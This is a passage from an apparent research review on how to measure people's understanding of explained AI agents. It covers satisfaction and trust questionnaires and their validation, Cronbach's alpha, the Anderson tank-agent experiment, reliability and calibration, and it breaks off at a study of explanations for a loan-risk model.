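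The researcher also has to choose what the boxes represent. For Ms. Pacman, "nearest ghost" and "number of ghosts within five steps" would give two different graphs, and the network may not respond to either in exactly that form. The researcher can use each graph to predict the agent's actions in new states and keep the more accurate one. A graph that predicts 80% of the actions is still wrong about the rest, so a participant who disagrees with it may be right.

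Finally, the graph has to describe the agent. Madumal and colleagues' graphs mostly describe the game, so a good player could work them out without watching the agent. Someone could reproduce such a graph perfectly and still fail to predict an agent that has learned to play oddly. If participants have already seen the graph as an explanation, a matching drawing may show only that they remember it.

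## Explanation-satisfaction and trust scales

Many researchers ask people to rate the explanation and the agent in a questionnaire, because it takes only a few minutes, far less than a set of concept maps. Gyevnar and Towers single out two questionnaires from Hoffman's group that researchers borrow. One measures explanation satisfaction with seven items, and the other measures trust with eight. People rate each item from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly").

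*Measures for explainable AI* defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. The scale doesn't test whether this feeling is justified.

### The items and how to score them

The table paraphrases the items, with "agent" in place of the blank that researchers fill in. The last column groups the items by what a person is actually rating.

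| Scale | Item | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The explanation lets me know how the agent works | Own feeling of understanding |
| | The explanation is satisfying | The explanation |
| | It has enough detail | The explanation |
| | It seems complete | The explanation |
| | It tells me how to use the agent | Own feeling of understanding |
| | It is useful for my goals | The explanation |
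| | It shows me how accurate the agent is | The explanation |
| Trust | I am confident in the agent and feel it works well | The agent |
| | What it does is very predictable | The agent |
| | It is reliable, and I can count on it to be right every time | The agent |
| | I feel safe relying on it for right answers | The agent |
| | It works fast | The agent |
| | I am wary of it (reversed) | The agent |
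| | It does the task better than a human novice | The agent |
| | I like using it to make decisions | Own liking |

A person's score is usually the average of their ratings. Agreeing with the wariness item means less trust, so the researcher subtracts that rating from 6, which turns 5 into 1 and 2 into 4. Suppose someone gives the cart 4 on the seven positive items and 2 on wariness. They score 4.0 with the reversal but 3.75 without it, even though their answers are consistent.

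The reversed item also helps to catch people who tick the same box for every item. Someone who ticks 5 throughout claims to be both fully confident and very wary. But reversing the wariness score only lowers their average from 5 to 4.5, so the researcher has to look at the wariness rating itself to notice. Even then, the answers may be honest, because a person can be confident that the cart will fetch gold from six steps away and wary of it at nine.

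The satisfaction scale has no reversed item, so anyone who tends to agree with statements will appear satisfied.

### What the ratings leave out

None of the 15 items tests whether the person understands the agent correctly. Ben could sincerely give 5 to "I know how the agent works" and "very predictable", even though he is the kind of satisfied but mistaken user that Hoffman's group warns about.

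Some items require a judgement that users can't make. To rate whether an explanation is complete, a person has to know what it omits. A user who doesn't know that distance affects the agent's choices, for example, won't notice that an explanation leaves it out. *Measures for explainable AI* offers nearly the same items as yes-or-no questions in its "goodness checklist", which is meant for independent researchers who did not create the explanation. They can judge completeness better than users can, at least if they know the agent.

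A satisfaction score can also be high mainly because people found the agent pleasant to work with. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) measured satisfaction with an AI agent by averaging ratings of statements written for the study, including one about enjoying the agent and one about enjoying the collaboration.

The wording causes two more problems in studies of reinforcement learning. First, people who got no explanation can't rate "this explanation". In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the group without explanations skipped those statements, even though researchers need that group to measure how much an explanation adds. Second, the trust items were written for decision aids, and it isn't obvious what "right answers" means for a cart that chooses between coins. A participant might take it to mean collecting the most points, always reaching the gold, or doing what they would have done themselves.

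### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often support a scale by reporting *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely people's answers to its items go together. For k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

An item's variance is the average squared distance of people's ratings from their mean. If the answers to different items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the items' variances, and alpha would be 0. If each person gave the same rating to every item, the variance of the total would be k times that sum, and alpha would be 1.

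Suppose four people read that the cart goes right because gold is worth more than silver, then rate three of the satisfaction items. Ben and Ana accept the explanation. Carla still suspects the battery is the reason. Dana has worked out how the cart weighs points against distance, so she can see that the explanation leaves out distance.

| | Know how it works | Satisfying | Seems complete | Total | Right about gold at nine steps? |
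|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | No |
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | No |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The variances of the three items are 2.5, 2 and 1, which sum to 5.5, and the variance of the total scores is 14.5. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Researchers commonly accept 0.70 and call values above 0.80 good. But the two most satisfied people are the two who get the nine-step case wrong, so the ratings in this example are consistent without measuring understanding.

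Alpha also rises with the number of items. If all items have similar variances and an average correlation of r with one another, then

α ≈ k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the items on a scale have an average correlation of 0.43 with each other, Cronbach's alpha is 0.69 for three items and 0.86 for eight. A researcher could therefore raise alpha by adding items that resemble the existing ones, without learning anything new about the participants.

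### Tests of the satisfaction scale

In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers to judge whether each of nine items in a draft of the satisfaction scale was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring explanation satisfaction. They then calculated a *content validity ratio* for each item, which runs from −1 to +1 and is above 0 when more than half of the raters support the item. They counted "useful" as support, whereas the method normally counts only "essential". The average ratio was 0.60 for computer scientists but 0.43 for people with doctorates, below the critical value of 0.50 that the researchers cite. They still concluded that agreement was reasonably high.

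Many raters found the item about irrelevant details in the explanation confusing. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it, although it was the scale's only reverse-scored item.

They report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent, because eight items with that correlation should give an alpha of about 0.95. The alpha also seems to come from the ratings of how essential the items were, since the report describes no other data at that point. If so, it shows that raters who considered one item essential tended to think the same of the others, not how consistently users answer.

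In a second test, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how computers predict hurricanes. The good hurricane explanation described a model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates what happens at their boundaries. The bad one was that computers look up the path that past hurricanes most often took from the same place. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average (standard deviation 3.40) and bad ones 30.00 (standard deviation 11.46), so ratings of the bad ones varied far more.

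The difference was large but, with so few people, only "marginally significant" (p < 0.08). The reported F value of 0.455 is inconsistent with that p-value, since it would give about 0.52. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, as 4.55 would give 0.077. The report also gives an average of 42.75, which is impossible on eight items with a maximum of 5 each, so the volunteers may have used the nine-item draft. The evidence supports the claim that people tend to rate an explanation lower when it has been deliberately made sparse, irrelevant and partly wrong, which is weaker than Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid. Explanations in real studies usually differ much less than these did.

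The final 2018 scale had eight items. The 2023 version omits the eighth, which was about whether the explanation helps people judge when to trust the agent and when not to, and was the item most closely related to the agent's limits. Some newer studies still use eight items, including *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which reports an alpha of 0.746. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which version each one used, particularly if the scores are totals.

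People may not distinguish satisfaction from related ideas when they rate explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used a different questionnaire to have 166 people rate explanations of how a system identifies fake reviews. It covered six qualities, including satisfaction, understandability, trust and persuasiveness. Alpha was between 0.71 and 0.88 for every quality, which looks fine, but satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants' answers hardly separated them. The study kept them as separate measures because earlier research treats them as different concepts. That is a reasonable argument for distinguishing the concepts, but it doesn't make the two scores separate evidence.

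The names of such measures can also mislead. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used "understandability" to mean that people felt they had understood the phrasing, mainly to filter out participants with poor English. Satisfaction in that study rose with ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. These qualities may have made people more satisfied, or a good general impression may have raised every rating.

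### Tests of the trust scales

Hoffman and colleagues did not test their trust scale in 2018. They asserted that it was reliable because most of its items overlap with older scales that had been shown to be reliable. The main one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems in general, has 12 items rated from 1 to 7. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Hoffman's item on wariness comes from this scale. Hoffman and colleagues criticised the Jian scale for including an item on the system's "integrity" without explaining what that means for a machine, and thought that its first four items all seemed to measure the same thing.

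Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested both scales on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

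| Video | Hoffman trust (1–5) | Jian trust (1–7) | Jian distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 3.55 | 4.53 | 2.13 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 1.73 | 1.78 | 4.60 |
| Car, safe driving | 3.14 | 4.13 | 2.63 |
| Car, unsafe driving | 1.65 | 1.86 | 4.69 |

Both scales clearly separated the good systems from the bad ones. The Hoffman scale had an alpha of 0.95, and its items fitted a single factor well, both overall and in nearly every check on the individual videos. The alpha is probably higher than a typical study would get, because it combines ratings of very good and very bad systems. A car that ignores a pedestrian lowers the ratings on almost every item, which raises the correlation between items.

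The Jian items split into two groups, trust and distrust. The wariness item fitted both groups about equally, and the item on familiarity with the AI fitted poorly. Scharowski and colleagues recommend dropping these two items and reporting trust and distrust separately, without reverse-scoring any items. Even with these changes, the fit was poor for three of the four videos. The team published the study in 2025 as *To Trust or Distrust AI*, which focuses on the Jian scale.

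It is less certain whether trust and distrust are separate. The distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, so they may group together partly because some people misread negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues say their design can't settle the question. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a low score on the Hoffman scale could come from someone who actively distrusts the agent or from someone who doesn't yet know what to think. An explanation should help these two people in different ways.

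Their participants only watched videos. Hoffman and colleagues intended the trust scale for people with considerable experience of the system, which someone who has seen five short clips of an agent doesn't have. They also advised against using the scale straight after an explanation, and recommended repeating it during a study because trust changes.

### Causability and mental effort

The *System Causability Scale*, which Holzinger and colleagues proposed in 2020, has ten items on qualities of an explanation such as its detail, completeness, understandability and timeliness. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that it mixes the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) removed one item and reworded three after experts reviewed a translation. The first remaining item asks whether the data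 included all the relevant known causal factors. A doctor might be able to judge that for a diagnosis, but Ben can't judge it for the cart.

The *NASA Task Load Index* measures how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare these six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that mattered more. Their choices determine how much weight each rating gets in the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

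A lower score after an explanation may mean that the explanation made the agent easier to understand, or that people stopped thinking about it. The performance rating doesn't distinguish these cases, because people rate how well they believe they did. Gyevnar and Towers suggest answering time as an objective substitute, but the study of the coffee-making robot showed that it doesn't always agree with people's ratings of effort.

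### Trust can fall as understanding improves

Trust is a poor measure of understanding because it should depend on how good the agent is. Suppose Ben wants a cart that always brings back gold. He expects this one to do so and gives it an average of 4.5 on the trust scale. Then an explanation shows him how distance counts against the gold, and he learns that the cart will often bring back silver instead. His predictions improve, but his trust should drop, so a researcher who used trust to judge the explanation would conclude that it had failed.

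Averaging trust scores across agents can lead to the same mistake. In a hypothetical study, an explanation raises trust in a strong agent from 3.4 to 3.9 and lowers trust in a weak agent from 3.0 to 2.2. The gap between the two agents grows from 0.4 to 1.7, so people distinguish them much better, even though average trust falls from 3.2 to 3.05. Researchers who want to know whether trust is appropriate therefore need to test at least two agents of different quality, or one agent in some situations where it does well and others where it does badly.

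A wider gap in trust doesn't prove understanding either. Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study trusted the failing chatbot 1.8 points less than the good one without being told how either worked, since they only had to notice that its answers were wrong.

Trust also depends on what is at stake. Scharowski and colleagues adopt a common definition from Lee and See, in which trust is an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Participants considered the safe car riskier than the correct chatbot (39 against 8 on a scale of 100) and trusted it somewhat less. The risk or another difference between the videos could explain the lower trust, but neither would mean that participants understood the car less well.

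*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes this perceived trust from demonstrated trust, which shows in what people do. A researcher could let participants choose in each layout whether to send the cart or fetch a coin themselves. Dana would send the cart when the gold is six steps away and go herself when it is nine. Her choices would show that she knows when to rely on the cart, which her average trust rating could not show.

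### Why use the scales at all

The scales are easy to administer, need no answer key and work for nearly any agent, including one whose goal or sub-goals researchers can't establish. Satisfaction also matters in practice, because people may ignore an informative explanation if they find it unsatisfying. Hoffman and colleagues note that developers of early medical expert systems found doctors unwilling to accept a diagnosis on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of a system may be how easily its intended users adopt it, but add that many users may be content with shallow explanations.

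Gyevnar and Towers agree that researchers should ask for people's opinions, because the answers can be compared with objective results. If people are confident but wrong about what an agent will do, an explanation may have left them worse off than having none.

They object that researchers often apply Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design, which can introduce bias, and then claim success from the ratings without testing whether the explanation achieved its purpose. They add that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the questions are phrased. Testing of the satisfaction scale has produced little evidence that it works, which supports their objection.

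Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the trust questionnaires they use, and they warn that even replacing "system" with "AI" can affect people's ratings. Some changes are unavoidable for agents that play games or drive carts. Researchers who make them should print the exact items and first test them on a few people to find out how they interpret phrases like "right answers". They should also report the answers to "I know how the agent works" separately, so that this item can be compared with predictive accuracy without the ratings of detail and usefulness mixed in.

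## Whether good descriptions go with good predictions

Prediction tests and description scores both check what people know about an agent, unlike satisfaction and trust ratings. A description score is the mark a researcher gives to a person's own account of how the agent works. If both measure the same mental model, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Anderson and colleagues collected both from all 124 people in their tank experiment, and the results only partly matched.

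### The tank experiment

The participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers left out computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

In the game, the tank stands between four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them at every decision point. It earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. Large forts start with more health than small ones, so they offer more points for damage, but they also do more damage to the tank. Once the tank destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the round ends when it dies. Its best target therefore depends on its own health as well as on what is in the quadrants.

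The researchers randomly assigned each lab session to one of four conditions, with 30 to 32 people in each: no explanation (the control), saliency maps, reward bars, or both. The group with both had far more to read, with up to four rows of saliency maps beside the bars, while the saliency group had one row.

After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decision points:

1. They saw the map and nothing else.
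2. They clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack, and wrote down why.
3. They then saw what the tank did, along with their group's explanation of it.

Participants received the explanation after making their prediction, so they could not get the answer from it. Each correct prediction earned one point, and guessing among the four quadrants would be correct 25% of the time. After the last decision point, participants described in writing the steps in the agent's method and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index.

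### Scoring the descriptions

Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, separately marked passages that seemed to reveal a participant's mental model, then discussed them as a group. From this they made a list of codes and assigned points to most of them. Four basic concepts were worth 25 points each, so an answer with all four and nothing else scored 100. The table shows the main codes.

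| What the participant writes | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent follows a consistent rule | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large targets (half of the fourth concept) | 12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets (the other half) | 12.5 |
| It passes over enemy tanks, or does little to protect friends | +10 |
| It has an exaggerated fear of hitting its own side | +10 |
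| It becomes reckless when it is about to die | +5 |
| It takes future rewards into account | +5 |
| It picks off weak targets | −5 |
| It protects its friends | −5 |
| It tries to keep itself alive | −15 |
| It has some other objective, such as attacking whatever is nearest | −15 |

Suppose a participant writes, "It always goes for enemies if it can. It adds up the points it expects and picks the biggest total, which usually means a big fort. It also tries to keep itself alive." This description earns 25 points for a consistent rule, 25 for choosing enemies, 25 for maximising the score and 12.5 for large targets. It loses 15 for the false claim about survival, so the total is 72.5.

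A much less detailed answer can also score well. "It always attacks enemies" states a consistent rule and the preference for enemies, so it should earn 50 points. But on a map with three enemy forts, that rule doesn't help anyone predict which one the tank will attack.

Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement, and then one of them coded the rest. For this figure they cite the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both people assigned by the number at least one of them assigned. Codes that neither person assigned don't count, so rare codes can't inflate the figure as they can plain percentage agreement. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the earlier conference paper on the same experiment, reports only that agreement was above 80%. The text of both papers gives the number of codes as 18, but the appendix of the 2020 article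 lists 25, a few of them worth no points. The researchers also tried other values for the bonuses and deductions, which hardly changed the comparison between groups.

### Who described the agent best

People given both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people given no explanation (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). The published analysis implies that their average score was about 23 points higher. But scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so many people with no explanation outscored people with both. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

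When the researchers pooled the groups, the people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The groups also noticed different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, as had all eight who noticed that the tank was too averse to hitting its own side. Only half of the participants saw the bars, so each of these results would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring if the bars made no difference. Other differences are less convincing. Ten of the 15 people who noticed the tank's recklessness near death had seen saliency maps, but a split like that would happen by chance about one time in seven.

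People who saw the reward bars also rated the task's mental demand significantly higher than the saliency group did (p = 0.007), by about half a standard deviation. The researchers left the control group out of this comparison because it had no explanation to work through.

### Who predicted the agent best

Prediction scores varied more between decision points than between groups, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

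| Decision points | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices. At 3 and 5 there was only one enemy | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| 4, 7 | The tank ignored an enemy tank and attacked something else | Every group scored 25% or less, but the two groups with reward bars did best |
| 6, 9, 11 | Explanations seemed to get in the way | The control group did best and the combined group worst |
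| 10, 12 | The tank chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | Every group scored 25% or less |

Each of the four groups, including the control group, predicted the agent's actions best at several decision points. Reward bars helped people describe the agent, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars also helped people predict it.

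The combined group's bad results at decision points 6, 9 and 11 could partly be luck. If the ranking of the four groups were random at every decision point, the control group would come first and the combined group last in at least three of the 14 about 10% of the time. But other evidence suggests that the combined group had too much to take in. The researchers estimated how long this group should need by taking the control group's time and adding the extra time used by the saliency map group and by the reward bar group. The combined group took longer than this estimate at every decision point. It also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Its members felt more time pressure than an estimate calculated in the same way (p = 0.015, apparently on a one-sided test). Some of the extra load may come from the additional rows of saliency maps, which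 the saliency group did not have to read.

The reasons people gave suggest another cause. On average, people in the control group cited something on the current map in 11.6 of their 14 predictions, compared with 9.1 in the reward-bar group. The reward-bar group tried to predict what the next explanation would look like 3.5 times on average, compared with once for the saliency group. For example, they might expect the tank to attack the object that would have the tallest bars. This is a sensible way to think about the agent, and it probably helps people write that it maximises its score, but it only gives the right prediction if they can guess the heights of the bars from the map.

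### Decision point 6

At this point the tank attacked the object in the second quadrant. A participant in the control group predicted this correctly, reasoning that the object had the least health of all the enemies. A participant in the combined group expected an attack on the fourth quadrant, reasoning that the tank first considers its own health, then which objects are friends or enemies, and that it attacks enemies with more health.

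If both people wrote these ideas into their final accounts, "It prefers enemies with more health" would earn 12.5 points. "It goes for the weakest enemy" would earn none and would probably lose 5 points for the code about picking off weak targets. The person who made the wrong prediction would then score 17.5 points higher on the description.

Perhaps the rubric describes only a tendency, and the tank usually prefers healthy targets but makes exceptions when other factors outweigh health. A person who knows the tendency would then predict correctly on most maps but not on this one. The control participant's rule seems to have failed elsewhere. The same person also expected an attack on an enemy tank partly because it had little health, which is one of the mistakes the article uses to show how people misread the agent.

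The other possibility is that the rubric is partly wrong. Its four concepts describe what the designers wanted the agent to do, which may not be what it learned. The top-scoring answer in the study included the claim that the tank always attacks the largest base with the most health. At decision point 10, the tank had three large forts available and chose neither the strongest nor the weakest, so the claim is false as stated.

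Some true statements don't help with prediction either. The exaggerated fear of hitting friends is worth 10 points but rarely shows in the tank's moves, so someone who understands it may predict those moves no better than someone who doesn't.

### What a person-by-person comparison could show

All of these results compare groups. Anderson and colleagues don't report a correlation between description and prediction scores, so the results don't show whether the individuals who described the agent well also predicted it well.

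The article gives indirect evidence on this. In the control group, people with at least ten hours of strategy gaming wrote better descriptions (r = 0.44), but gaming experience had almost no relation to their predictions (r = 0.09). Gaming experience therefore seems to have helped this group describe the agent but not predict it, perhaps because gamers have the vocabulary for explaining a strategy. In the combined group, both correlations were slightly negative (−0.19 and −0.06).

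The game and the study materials are public, and they are enough to test the rubric. A researcher could turn each concept into a rule, such as "attack the largest enemy, and the healthiest if there is a tie", and count how often the rule matches the tank's choice at the 14 decision points and on many new maps. A rule from a 25-point concept ought to match more of the tank's choices than a rule from a 5-point concept. If it doesn't, the rubric could be the reason for a low correlation between descriptions and predictions.

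With the participants' answers as well, the researcher could calculate the correlation between description and prediction scores within each group. Pooling all 124 people could hide a positive correlation that exists in every group, because the explanations raised description scores and may have lowered some prediction scores. The researcher could also match codes with the questions that depend on them. For example, people who wrote that the tank passes over enemy tanks should have done better at decision points 4 and 7 than people who didn't, whatever their total scores. This result would be much better evidence of a shared mental model than a correlation between total scores.

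The experiment by St-Cyr and Burns, in which better diagrams did not go with better predictions, is no more encouraging.

### People who control a system well but can't explain it

Psychologists found a similar gap decades earlier in people who operate a system themselves. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people learn to control small computer-simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk while they worked. Talking without instruction improved neither.

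One of the tasks that researchers use for this is a sugar factory. The player chooses a number of workers in each round and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. With production P in thousands of tons and workers W in hundreds, the rule is

new P = 2 × W − old P

Values above 12 count as 12, values below 1 count as 1, and in about two thirds of the rounds the result is also one too high or one too low. Without the random part, if the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, it makes 11,000. If the player keeps the same 800 workers, production falls back to 5,000, which few people would expect. A good player hires 700 workers to get from 5,000 tons to 9,000 and then 900 to stay there.

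Better players gave significantly worse answers to the questions. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two separate ways of learning, one deliberate and easy to report, the other passive and hard to put into words. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) proposes a simpler explanation. There are 144 combinations of old production and number of workers. Players who soon reach the target stay near it and see only a few combinations, while players who keep missing see more. The questions cover the whole range of combinations, so worse players have an advantage.

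They tested this with 38 students, who played two blocks of 30 rounds and then answered 12 questions. The students saw an average of about 20 different combinations per block. They got about 5 of the 12 questions right, where guessing would give about 3, since near misses also counted. Across two experiments, Buchner and colleagues found that people who controlled the factory better saw fewer combinations, and that people who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly, although both effects held only under certain conditions. They also expect the relation to change with experience, because beginners will do badly at both tasks and people who have worked out the formula will do well at both. For the latter, they cite Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989), which used four experiments to examine when skill and reportable knowledge go together.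 In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that it matters a great deal how obvious the link is between a decision and the action that follows.

Participants in these studies controlled a system, whereas participants in Anderson and colleagues' tank study watched one. Many of the written questions also asked what the factory would produce next, so the studies compare skill at controlling a system with both prediction and explanation. This comparison matters most for researchers who judge people's mental models by how well those people work in a team with an agent, because a person may cooperate smoothly and still do badly on a prediction test.

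Buchner and colleagues' explanation does, however, apply to observers. Ana answered the question about the nine-step layout wrongly because she had seen so little of the cart. Someone who had watched more varied rounds would do better on the same questions without being a better learner.

### How noise hides agreement

Two measures can also seem to disagree because one or both of them are noisy. Reliability, when researchers express it as a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest is luck, such as a fortunate guess, a misread map or an account that someone wrote in a hurry. If the luck in one measure is unrelated to the luck in the other, then

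observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between how well people describe an agent and how well they predict it is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.3 for the prediction score and 0.6 for the description score. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.25, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that descriptions and predictions have little to do with each other. These numbers are invented because Anderson and colleagues report neither reliability. They do report 90.2% agreement between coders, but that measures whether two coders score the same answer alike, not whether a participant would write an equally good answer on another day.

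A reliability of 0.3 is plausible for 14 predictions. For someone who can predict half of the tank's moves, luck gives the score over 14 questions a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If people's real accuracies have a standard deviation of only 9 points, the reliability is 9² / (9² + 13²), or about 0.3. Questions that nearly everyone gets right, like decision point 5, or wrong, like decision point 10, lower the reliability because they barely distinguish between people.

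Adding questions averages out the luck. If a test becomes n times as long with questions of the same kind,

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

This is the formula that makes Cronbach's alpha rise as a questionnaire gets longer. In the invented example it gives these results:

| Prediction questions | Reliability of the prediction score | Observed correlation |
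|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 56 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 140 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Even with unlimited predictions, the observed correlation would be lower than the true correlation of 0.6, because the descriptions are noisy too. A second written description from each person, for example about a different set of rounds, would raise the reliability of the descriptions from 0.6 to 0.75. With 56 predictions, the observed correlation would then be 0.41 instead of 0.37.

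The number of people also matters. In a group of 31, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, so a researcher who analysed only the control group would probably miss a correlation of 0.25. With all 124 people, 0.18 would be enough, but only if differences between the groups didn't distort the result.

A test with many decisions takes a long time when people have up to eight minutes for each, as they did with the tank. People spent much of that time writing reasons and studying explanations, so a researcher could keep the 14 full decision points and then add several dozen questions that need only a click.

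If both reliabilities are known, a researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This estimate is imprecise when the reliabilities are low. In the example, the divisor is about 0.42, so the division more than doubles any sampling error in the observed correlation. An observed correlation of 0.45 would give an estimate of 1.06, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

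Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why the better players of the sugar factory consistently gave worse answers. It also can't explain the disagreement between scores that arises when a rubric awards points for a belief that leads to wrong predictions. If the tank often attacks weak enemies, each extra question of that type would make this disagreement clearer.

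## How far self-reported understanding departs from predictive accuracy

People can be wrong about how well they understand an agent, so researchers have to check their ratings against something else, most obviously how accurately they predict what the agent will do. Most of the evidence suggests that ratings can't replace a prediction test, although ratings and accuracy are sometimes correlated.

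### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the predictions they are 70% sure of turn out right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

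Ben scored 80% on one test of the cart and 50% on another, because the tests differed in how many layouts had the gold within range. If he was 90% sure of every prediction, he was overconfident by 10 points on the first test and 40 on the second. Measured overconfidence therefore depends on the choice of test states, as predictive accuracy does.

Someone who is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others can have an overconfidence of zero. To catch this, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and average the gaps:

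calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |group's confidence − group's accuracy|

Confidence can be well calibrated and still not show which predictions are right. Suppose Ana and Dana each predict ten moves of a tank choosing among four targets, and each gets six right. Ana says she is 60% sure every time, so her calibration error is zero, but her confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. Dana is 90% sure of five predictions, all of them right, and 30% sure of the other five, of which one is right. Her calibration error is 10 points, but anyone relying on her predictions would know which ones to double-check. Researchers should therefore also report whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

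Comparing the confidence of good and bad performers can be misleading. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their skills, to regression to the mean, though how much is debated. If 100 people each had a 35% chance of answering any question correctly and knew it, luck alone would give the lowest-scoring quarter on a 16-question test an average of about 20% and the highest-scoring quarter about 50%. The lowest quarter would look overconfident by 15 points and the highest underconfident by 15, although everyone was perfectly calibrated.

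### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have known for a long time that people overrate their understanding of how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
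3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

"The misunderstood limits of folk science: an illusion of explanatory depth" (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) found that people rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain them. People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. An agent's policy resembles a mechanism more than a list of capitals, so people are likely to overestimate their understanding of agents too.

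One proposed cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may mistake functional understanding, such as knowing how to operate a device, for mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how its parts interact to produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Ben may likewise give himself 5 out of 5 for "I know how the agent works" because he knows that the cart collects coins. He is right in the functional sense, but the researcher who uses his rating to measure his mental model probably meant the mechanistic one.

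Trying to explain something may also lower people's confidence in general. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of several things, explain one of them, and rate them all again. In all three experiments, ratings also fell for the things people hadn't explained. For example, explaining a zipper lowered their ratings for how snow forms. The experiments had 240, 327 and 264 participants. The last two included a control group that explained nothing, because ratings often fall the second time people are asked, even if they do nothing in between.

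Self-ratings of understanding are harder to interpret when a study combines several instruments. If participants write an account of the agent before they fill in a satisfaction scale, their ratings may drop because writing made them more modest, not because they found a specific gap in their knowledge. These ratings aren't comparable with ratings from a study in which people only watched videos.

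### The illusion with an explained AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion. Their system was a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees), not a reinforcement learning agent, and it predicted the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan.

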